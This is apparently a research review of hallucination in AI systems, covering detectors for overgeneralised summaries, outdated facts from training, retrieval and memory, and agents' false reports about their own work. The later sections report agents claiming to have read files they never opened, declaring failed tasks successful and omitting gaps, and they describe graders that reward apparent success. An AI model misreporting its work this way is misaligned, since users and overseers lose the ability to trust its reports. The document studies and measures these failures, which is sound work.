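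Two of the ten types concern scope. For overgeneralisation, every claim in the text had to be narrow, and at least three or four had to be limited to a particular region, period, client group or product. For omitted qualifiers, the text had to hedge at least four or five important claims, so that a careless summary might change "may acquire" to "will acquire". The other eight types include swapped company names, wrong numbers and invented causes.

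GPT-4.1 labelled each summary by checking it for claims that the source did not support, using the source and a list of key facts. The researchers ran this check twice and counted a summary as hallucinated if either run found a fault. Of the 200 texts, 171 received a valid label.

The detectors did poorly on this set. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Its AUROC on GPT-5.4's summaries was 0.492, no better than guessing. In 99% of the hallucinated cases, all the sampled summaries fell into one group, so the method found no disagreement. The best detector, which measures graded differences between answers instead of grouping them, reached 0.750 on GPT-5.4's summaries. It scored only 0.468 on GPT-4.1-mini's, so the better result may not carry over to another model.

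Overgeneralisation probably makes this weakness worse. If a model leaves out "in the Asia-Pacific region" every time, its summaries will agree with one another. If it leaves the phrase out only sometimes, the narrow and broad versions still share most of their words, so the software may group them together. If either happens, repeating the task will not expose the missing limit, but comparing the summaries with the source could.

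The AUROC values pool all the error types, so they do not measure how well any detector found overgeneralisation. A text built to provoke one type of error may also provoke another, or none. If the 200 texts were divided evenly among the ten types and the control, each would have about 18, too few for a precise score.

The GPT-4.1 judge was better equipped to catch this failure than the detectors under test, because it had the source and its instructions included separate labels for overgeneralised claims and omitted qualifiers. But its verdicts served as the correct answers in the experiment, so the detectors' scores don't measure how often the judge itself missed a dropped qualifier.

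## Statements that are out of date

An outdated claim, unlike an overgeneralised one, can match its source exactly and still be false, as with the Harbour Museum's 9 a.m. opening time.

### Facts with a start and an end

Many facts are true only for a period. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fact as a series of values, each with a start and end date. The correct answer for a date t is the value hᵢ for which startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ.

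*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. A landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord rejects the objection because it is not a signed letter. Until 1 January 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code required a written objection with a handwritten signature. Since then it has required only "text form", which includes email, so the objection is valid.

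Suppose an agent reports that the objection is invalid, and a checker compares this claim with a 2024 copy of the code. The copy supports the claim, so the checker passes it.

The newest copy is not always the right one to check against. If the tenant had sent the email in December 2024, the old copy would give the right answer and the new one the wrong answer. The checker therefore has to determine t in W_t before it can choose its evidence. For "Who is the prime minister?", t is the day of the answer, but for a legal dispute it is usually the day of the event.

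An agent may give an outdated value because the model recalled it from training, a search returned an old document, or the agent's memory kept an entry that a newer one had replaced. The trajectory shows which documents and memory entries the model received, which helps to identify the last two causes. If the model received nothing relevant, it is harder to tell whether a wrong value is outdated or invented.

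### Old values recalled from training

Elbadry and colleagues tried to make that distinction. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies or products. Each question asks who held the position in a given year between 2010 and 2026. The dates came from Wikidata, a public database.

The researchers compared each answer with the full list of holders and sorted it into one of five knowledge states. The examples below come from Llama 2, whose training data end in September 2022.

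| State | Has the fact changed since training? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney chairing the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba owning Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who left before the training data end | Tuchel coaching PSG in 2026 (it was Luis Enrique) |
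| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder when the training data end | Wolf governing Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Bilić coaching NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (it was Jelavić) |

The labels are easy to misread. "Obsolete-current" refers to what most people would call an outdated answer, such as naming Wolf, while "stale recall" refers to an answer that was already out of date when training ended.

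The six models, all small (2 to 9 billion parameters), gave 2,989 answers in the last three states. About 72% were confabulations, 15% were stale recalls and 13% were obsolete-current. The models invented a name far more often than they repeated an old one. The true share of confabulations may be somewhat lower, because the software counted an ambiguous match as no match.

Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate stale recall from confabulation. The probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations as the model begins its answer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.995 across the six models, with a mean of 0.96. Some of these scores rest on few cases. Qwen 2.5 produced only 18 stale recalls, so a test set holding a fifth of the facts would include about four, and the 95% interval for the model's score runs from 0.76 to 0.98. The probe also did not have to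 separate obsolete-current answers from inventions, a distinction that would matter more in practice.

A second probe predicted whether a fact had changed since training, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95. Existing methods, most of which look for signs of uncertainty or error, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. One reason is that models can be confident about old values. Confidence was higher for 31% of stale recalls than for the median correct answer.

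What the second probe detects is less clear. A model should have no information about events after its training, so the probe presumably detects something correlated with change, perhaps that coaches lose their jobs more often than owners sell. The researchers tried to exclude such explanations by asking two models the same questions about changes that happened between their training cutoffs. The older model's probe gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. This rules out explanations that depend on the question alone, but perhaps not the simpler one that the probe detects whether the year in the question falls after the model's cutoff.

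### Old documents that overturn correct answers

Retrieval is the usual remedy for old training data, but it can also replace a correct answer with an outdated one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in official guidance and rules: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in online platform policies and 60 in software. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without a document and wrongly after receiving an outdated one.

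Outdated text overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's when a neutral header gave the document's year. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. Such an instruction is plausible because developers want agents to keep to their sources. With this instruction, the rates ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and four domains.

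Larger models were not reliably safer. The 91% figure is for Llama 3.1 70B in medicine, and one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. When the researchers supplied an up-to-date document, the models they tested followed it in 97–100% of cases. The models seem to have followed almost any document they received. However, each "document" was a one-line recommendation with a year, and a full web page might contain more signs of its age.

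To find out what would help, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a clear end date. They showed a model the same old text twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the text was valid at the first date and out of date at the second. The score is the share of old answers at the first date minus the share at the second. A model that always switched from the old answer at the second date would score 1.

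| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched almost perfectly once the text stated when the old advice stopped applying. Their low scores when given only dates are partly unavoidable, because a 2019 document and a 2024 question don't show whether anything changed in between. A model that doesn't already know about the change has little basis for switching.

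A model could recognise an outdated document and still be misled by it. When asked about each document's status, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also wrongly gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate prompt that told it to follow the document, it answered incorrectly on 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document.

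Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep old documents away from the model by re-ranking search results on both topic and date. With accurate dates, this lowered the failure rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for two models in law and medicine, but outdated text still overturned 53–61% of the models' correct answers. Re-ranking made little difference when dates were missing, and with wrong dates it never put the up-to-date document first.

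### Questions about the past, and filtering by date

Favouring new documents causes errors when a question is about the past. Prior and colleagues tested for these errors as well as for outdated answers, using questions on six German statutes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from successive versions of the same provisions, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 for the test.

In 115 questions, the law had changed after the tested models' training cutoff, as in the tenancy case. In the other 197, an older version of the law applied. One of these describes a police officer who ordered a blood sample from a driver on 3 March 2017, although a judge was available to decide. Police have been able to order such tests themselves since 24 August 2017, so a model that applies today's law will wrongly classify the order as lawful.

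Under the proposed remedy, software extracts the date from the question and, before searching, discards every version of the law that was not in force then. The system then finds relevant sections either by embedding similarity or by having the model pick them from the statute's table of contents. The results table shows the percentage of answers with a fully correct legal conclusion, excluding the 84 questions that combined several provisions. The two ends of a range are the results of the two search methods.

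| Model | Version that applies | Model alone | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24 | 63 | 83–87 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35 | 64 | 79–81 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Old | 37 | 40 | 44–50 |

A correct conclusion can be a lucky guess, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer. ChatGPT-5.1 alone reached the right conclusion in 40% of cases, but none of its answers received full marks for legal reasoning. Refusals lowered some other scores. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, declined to answer 22 of its 115 questions, as the prompt allowed. An LLM judge scored the answers and agreed fairly well with a legal expert on a sample of 192 (kappa 0.75).

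The table overstates the date filter's effect, since the filtered systems also had a curated database of statutes. Prior and colleagues removed the filter for a subset of questions and report a "substantial drop in accuracy", but give no figure. The filter needs a date in the question and a record of when each version of a statute applied. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of such records, so the researchers used a private website.

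Web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones. This fits the idea that search engines favour current versions of a law. But the other settings showed no significant difference, and the researchers call their evidence for a bias towards recent law mixed.

Models have the same difficulty with older versions of medical guidelines. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built 721 multiple-choice questions from clinical guidelines that later editions had changed. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". When a question named the year of the older guideline, the models' accuracy was only 25–54% of their accuracy on current guidelines.

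Those percentages are ratios of historical to current accuracy, so a model that answered 60% of current questions correctly would answer only 15–32% of the historical ones correctly. The low end is worse than guessing at random on the four-option medical questions, so models may often have given today's advice for the earlier year. Adding search tools changed accuracy by −3% to +14%.

Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy on current guidelines was gradually lower for more recent ones, with no sharp drop at a model's cutoff. They suggest this is because newer guidelines appear less often in the training data. If so, a checker cannot rely on a model to be correct about everything published before its cutoff.

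### Replaced entries in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions and search them later. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. An ordinary memory stores both facts, and a search for the port returns both because the sentences are almost identical.

Software can't reliably tell that a new statement contradicts an old one by measuring how similar they are. In 98 labelled pairs of sentences, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original (0.81) than restatements were (0.80), since changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. Yadav's system, MemStrata, instead stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value. When a new entry has the same subject and relation as an old one but a different value, MemStrata gives the old entry an end date and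 stops retrieving it.

Yadav compared ordinary retrieval with MemStrata on four sets of 20 to 30 changes to code and settings. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15–40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0–3% of the time with MemStrata.

In these tests, the old and new entries differed only in the changed value. Labels such as "[OUTDATED]" or "(legacy)" would have let a model pick the right entry by reading the label, even if the memory had no way of tracking time. When Yadav removed such a label from an earlier version of one test, the baseline systems' accuracy fell by up to 14 points. Real notes seldom carry these labels, because each note was current when the agent wrote it, so a test that includes them overstates how well ordinary memory works.

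But the test suits MemStrata unusually well, because every change fits the pattern of one subject, one relation and one value, and the baseline had no information about which entry came first. A fairer baseline would date each entry, although Ahmed and colleagues' results with dates alone suggest that small models might use the dates poorly.

Yadav, the paper's sole author, is affiliated with MemStrata.dev, the company that shares the system's name, and the system is described as a product in the draft. Yadav therefore appears to have a commercial interest in the results, so independent replication would be valuable.

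### Whether LLM judges check that a document is current

An LLM judge that reviews an agent's citations could catch outdated sources, especially if it also receives a record of which documents have replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on 48 replacements among the technical documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, known as RFCs. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. For each replacement, they wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

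- **Fault.** The answer cites the old document after its replacement has appeared.
- **Control.** The answer cites the new document for the same date.
- **Date control.** The answer cites the old document for a date before the replacement existed.
- **Decoy.** The answer cites an older document from another pair, which a newer one has updated but not replaced.

The date control shows whether a judge objects to every old citation, and the decoy shows whether it objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists. A judge counted as catching a fault only if it gave as its reason that the cited document had been replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentences in the abstracts that stated the replacement or named the other document.

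Given a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup in the record would catch all 48. The more revealing test removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record headed as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
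|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Most accepted the record and passed the answer without comment. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true but did not restore the lost detections. Calling the record unverified or warning of gaps helped three of the judges considerably, though for Claude the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

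False alarms returned along with those gains. Given only the texts, the judges wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 decoys as outdated. GPT-5.5 flagged none when the record was presented as authoritative, but 10 when it was presented as an unverified note and 8 with the warning. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge weighing it against the texts would have had no reason to flag more of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges had mostly gone back to relying on the texts.

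When the judges relied on the texts, they seem to have treated similarity to a newer document as evidence of replacement. Every decoy they flagged with the texts alone had a title nearly identical to that of the newer document. An RFC that replaces another tends to repeat much of the old abstract, so similarity is often a good clue in this collection but may be a poor one elsewhere. Some of the flagged decoys are also debatable, because the newer document introduced a new version of the protocol.

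False alarms about dates or replacement were rare on the other correct answers, affecting at most one of 48 controls and three of 48 date controls with the texts alone. But if every complaint is counted, the judges objected to between 10 and 22 of the 48 controls, which cited the current document. The researchers suspect that their question format provoked these objections, because it used the old document's title.

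These results suggest running the lookup separately and giving the judge only the texts, so that a gap in the record can't lead it to drop a correct finding. The judge would still raise false alarms on updated documents. This approach would also work only if someone had already found the newer document. The judges in this study were always given it, but when an agent retrieves only the old page, its judge has nothing to compare that page with.

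## False reports by agents about their own work

An agent's claims about its own work, such as "I checked the registry" in the invented trial summary, can be checked against the trajectory itself. In this respect they are easier to check than outdated claims, which can be hard to refute because the newer document may be missing from the trajectory.

### Comparing the report with the trajectory

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces this comparison to two yes-or-no judgments. For an instruction x, a trajectory τ and a final report R, φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the trajectory supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that the agent did so. The report is unfaithful when φ_exec = 0 and φ_report = 1. If the agent fails and says so, both values are 0, so the report is faithful.

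*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* judges each claim in a report separately, because a single verdict per run misses reports that are only partly wrong. A claim is unfaithful if the records contradict it or do not fully support it. In one case, a coding agent did create four new to-do files, but it then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10.

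Neither test requires judging what the agent intended. An agent might falsely claim to have read a file because it lost track of what it had done during a long run, because another agent told it so, or because its training rewarded reports that sound complete. The log and the report could look the same in all three cases. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a mismatch between the log and the report is not evidence of intent.

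*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a case in which intent would be very hard to establish. The researchers asked a model to review a mathematical proof with one faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly without mentioning the change, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar proof instead of checking the one it was given.

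### Whether a false work report is a hallucination

The same paper separates overclaiming from hallucination, arguing that researchers judge hallucinations against the input or world knowledge, and overclaims against the agent's own tool records. But those records are part of the model's input when it writes its report, so Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination covers false work reports too. Badave and colleagues explicitly include such reports among procedural errors.

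Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, takes a middle position. He accepts that a false claim of success can be viewed as a hallucination about task completion, but notes that the agent's tool outputs and the state of its environment trigger it, rather than the model's internal generation alone.

The broad definitions seem right about how these reports relate to evidence, because a sentence that contradicts a tool result in the context is unfaithful in the ordinary sense. The reasons for a separate name are mainly practical. A fact-checker that searches the web can't check whether an agent opened a file, and giving the agent more documents won't correct its account of what it did with them. A low hallucination rate on a general-knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that an agent reports its own work accurately.

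### Reviews that left files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduces OverclaimBench, a test with five file-review tasks. Agents audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. The tasks are long but feasible. All the tools work, and each set of files fits in the context window of every proprietary model tested. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

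The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line found in no other file appeared in a tool result. Lines read by a subagent, a second agent given part of the work, also counted. This rule is lenient, because reading only the first line of a long file is enough. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

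An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared what the agent delivered with the list of untouched files and sorted these 774 runs into three groups:

- **Explicit false claim (52.8%).** Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.
- **Omission (27.5%).** GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.
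- **Admission (19.6%).** Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described the unread ones as the main gap.

The paper counts both explicit false claims and omissions as "misleading", which gives its headline figure of 80.4%. The table shows how much the mix of the two differed between models. Its last three columns are rounded percentages of each model's incomplete runs.

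| Model | Runs with untouched files (%) | Explicit false claim | Omission | Misleading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56 | 40 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58 | 37 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34 | 56 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 63 | 22 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64 | 19 | 83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74 | 9 | 82 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10 | 66 | 76 |
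| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74 | 2 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58 | 8 | 67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59 | 0 | 59 |

Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 have almost the same total, but Grok's reports mostly left out the gap, while Fable's mostly denied it. An automated checker that tests each sentence against the log can catch Fable's claim to have read everything, but it may pass a Grok report in which every sentence is true. To catch an omission, the checker also needs a list of the files the user asked for.

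Counting a review as complete if the agent touched every file probably makes the agents look better than they were. One GPT-5.6-sol run touched every proof and reported having read all 240, but it read only 57% of the lines. Its review still counted as complete. The rule could also make agents look worse, because a single untouched document out of 519 made a run incomplete. The researchers built large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates should not be applied to short tasks.

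As a consistency check, the judge assessed each of the 774 runs eight times. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the runs. When its verdicts on a run differed, they were mostly split between explicit claims and omissions. These results show that the judge is consistent, but they don't show whether people would agree with its verdicts.

### Delegation and missed defects

Handing work to subagents might help, since each one has less to read. To test this, the researchers ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five tasks, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. However, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

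The paper concludes that subagents do not improve honesty, but a user would probably care more about the share of all runs with misleading reports, which the published figures imply fell from 46% to about 31% with subagents. The rise in the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports is hard to interpret, because delegation changed which reviews were incomplete. For Claude Opus 5, only six incomplete reviews remained.

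Each collection also contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Runs with an explicit false claim missed 58.2% of the defects they should have found, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. Omission runs missed 42.0%. Runs that admitted the gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

Agents failed to report the defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence appeared in a tool result, and 1.8% when some or all of it did not. A false claim of full coverage removes the user's reason to look again, though it does not cause the agent to miss the defect.

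### Failed tasks reported as finished

Advani studied "false success", where an agent reports completing a task but the final state of its environment shows that the task failed. He used existing runs from two benchmarks in which software checks that state. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of those failures (35.6%, or about 6% of all runs), the agent claimed success, for example by reporting a refund that the database did not contain.

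The share of failures was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop, but 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer can also check the result. Independent checking could explain the difference, though Advani cautions that a single setting with 15 cases can't establish this. Among the eight model families, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

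AppWorld tests agents on personal apps such as email and payments, and some of these agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%. These runs used much older models, including GPT-4o.

### False reports in real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. The model found 16,118 such episodes, and two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

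The 22.58% is a share of these episodes, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, so they occurred in at most 18% of sessions, which is the share if each came from a different session. The count excludes false reports that no developer noticed or mentioned.

The share of misalignment episodes with inaccurate self-reporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the growth was not statistically significant within code editors or within command-line tools alone. The share was 27% on the command line and 20% in code editors, and command-line sessions became more frequent late in the period, so this shift may explain part of the growth. The overall rate of misalignment per user message fell over the same months, so the larger share does not show that false reports became more frequent.

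*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* starts from 1,221 of these annotations. The researchers kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem, which left 395 claims. The records for 339 of them were good enough to establish what was wrong, and the researchers sorted these into eleven subtypes in four categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several.

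| Category | Share of 339 claims | What the agent misstates | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Completeness, the conditions handled, or what an intermediate result proves | Promising that a plugin would start normally after a test with a simulated client, when it still hung |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Quantities, actions or check results | Reporting 14 pending items when there were 10 |
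| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | Causes or technical rules | Blaming one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The source, object or version concerned | Reporting that a code change contained a fix made an hour after the change was merged |

The shares cover mistakes that users noticed and agents conceded. Users notice a plainly broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation, which can go unchallenged for a long time, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims.

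Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). Some of that time and effort went into finishing or repairing the work, which someone would have had to do even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of the messages examined, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions, though failing software may have annoyed them as much as the false claim did.

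To estimate how common false claims are without relying on complaints, the researchers sampled and annotated 435 other work reports, no more than one per session. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports had two or more. They do not present this rate as an estimate for the whole collection, because some sessions had no usable report and some claims remained unresolved.

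### Why these rates cannot be compared

| Study | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---:|---|
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | 80.4% | File reviews with at least one untouched file |
| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | 37.24% | Sampled coding reports, whether or not the work was complete |
| Advani | 35.6% | Failed tau2-bench runs |
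| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected |

The 80.4% and the 37.24% would not be comparable even if they had the same denominator. OverclaimBench tests only claims about which files the agent read, in tasks designed to be demanding. Its 80.4% also includes omissions, where the report may contain no false claim. The annotators of the coding reports looked for any unfaithful claim about the work, including wrong causes and wrong totals, in whatever tasks developers set. Explicit false claims occurred in 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs, which is close to 37.24% only by coincidence.

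### Training pressure and developers' own reports

Developers now look for this behaviour too. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's 2026 system cards (documents published with a model's release) for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

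Agents may learn to make false reports if the grader in training sees a convincing report but can't tell whether the agent did the work. A false account of complete work may then score higher than an honest account of partial work. False reports could also arise without grading mistakes. If the training tasks were short enough that a model always did what it reported, nothing in training distinguished finishing the work from claiming to have finished, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. Neither explanation is tested directly in the paper.

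OpenAI attributed false claims by an older model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. This suggests that honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to feasible tasks that the agent left unfinished. The training may still have had an effect, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare.

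### How FaithDetector checks a report

FaithDetector, from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and works through a report claim by claim:

1. It receives the complete report and the trajectory up to that point, without the user's later complaints or the agent's admissions.
2. It identifies the checkable claims in the report.
3. It compares each claim with the records, guided by the four categories. For a completion claim, for example, it checks whether the work covered everything the claim includes.
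4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with an excerpt, the evidence and a reason.

The researchers compared it with simply asking the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" This baseline could also read and search the trajectory, but it was given no categories or required format. They matched the faults each method flagged to 2,356 annotated claims from 409 reports, and counted unflagged claims as passed.

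| Method | Macro-F1 | Precision on unfaithful claims | Recall on unfaithful claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FaithDetector | 93.06% | 90.93% | 86.98% |
| Plain prompt | 80.42% | 78.75% | 59.71% |

FaithDetector's macro-F1 is 12.64 points higher than the plain prompt's (95% interval 9.71 to 15.49). Based on the scores, about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector found roughly 420 of them with about 40 false alarms, while the plain prompt found roughly 290 with nearly 80 false alarms.

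In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the false claim, but the plain prompt did not. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because no later step confirmed that the file existed. The annotators had accepted this claim because the command normally creates that file.

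### How much the 93% establishes

The team that built FaithDetector also produced the labels used to score it. One author annotated the sampled reports and another verified the annotations, which is weaker than two people labelling independently because the verifier starts from an existing answer. The study's kappa of 0.757 for independent coding applies to the eleven subtypes of disputed claims, not to the labels used to score FaithDetector.

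FaithDetector also uses the same categories as the researchers who labelled the data. If they overlooked a kind of false claim when drawing up the taxonomy, both the labels and the detector may miss it, and the detector's score would not fall. The researchers acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. Independent annotators who had never seen the taxonomy would provide a better test.

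The score excludes unresolved claims, so the 93.06% applies only to claims that the records can settle. Excluding the others makes sense when no one can supply the right answer, but in practice a detector also has to deal with claims whose evidence is missing or ambiguous, and these are presumably the hardest.

The 13-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the taxonomy, because FaithDetector also had instructions to judge every claim. With the plain prompt, the model was asked only whether it could find any faults, which may have encouraged it to stop after a few. A baseline with instructions to judge every claim, but without the categories, would separate the two effects. The sample is also narrow, since the sessions come from public code repositories and Tang and colleagues note that Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses in this collection.

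### Judges that trust a confident ending

Advani had much worse results with LLM judges. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read tau2-bench runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Sonnet 4.5 had the best AUROC for distinguishing false successes from real ones, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the full task specification, it scored 0.63. Three of the judges rated runs that ended in confident language 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

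A far simpler detector did better. It counts words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to rare ones, and feeds the result to decision trees trained on labelled runs. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. But it depends heavily on the vocabulary of each setting, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse.

Advani also reports that this detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. His figures don't support that ratio. When each method flags 10% of runs, the detector has 72% recall and 50% precision, and the judge has 13% and 58%. By these figures, false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of runs are defective, flagging 10% of them can't find more than about 22% of the defects.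 The AUROC gap is better evidence, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

The AppWorld comparison, in which the detector scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, is even less informative about the judges. They were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and every run they saw had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and scored 0.5.

### Internal signals of a false report

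Xu and colleagues tried to detect false reports from a model's internal activations instead of its text. They ran three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on tasks with missing files or restricted tools, and on similar tasks where everything worked. Their probe combines activations from the first step, the two or three most recent steps and the final step into a risk score.

The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 across the three models, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best LLM judge. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, are much less capable than current models. Also, all the false reports came from obstructed tasks, while many of the honest ones came from tasks where nothing was wrong. Part of the probe's score may therefore come from recognising obstructed tasks.

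If the risk score exceeds 0.5 during a run, the full system, MCAIR, also tells the agent to review whether its evidence supports its progress. MCAIR repeats this check before the final report. The table shows the percentage of runs with a false report for the two models tested.

| Instruction to the agent | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-12B with MCAIR | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with MCAIR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
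| Complete the task and don't give up easily | 57.9 | 18.4 | 80.9 | 19.7 |
| Neutral | 57.9 | 19.3 | 73.6 | 16.4 |
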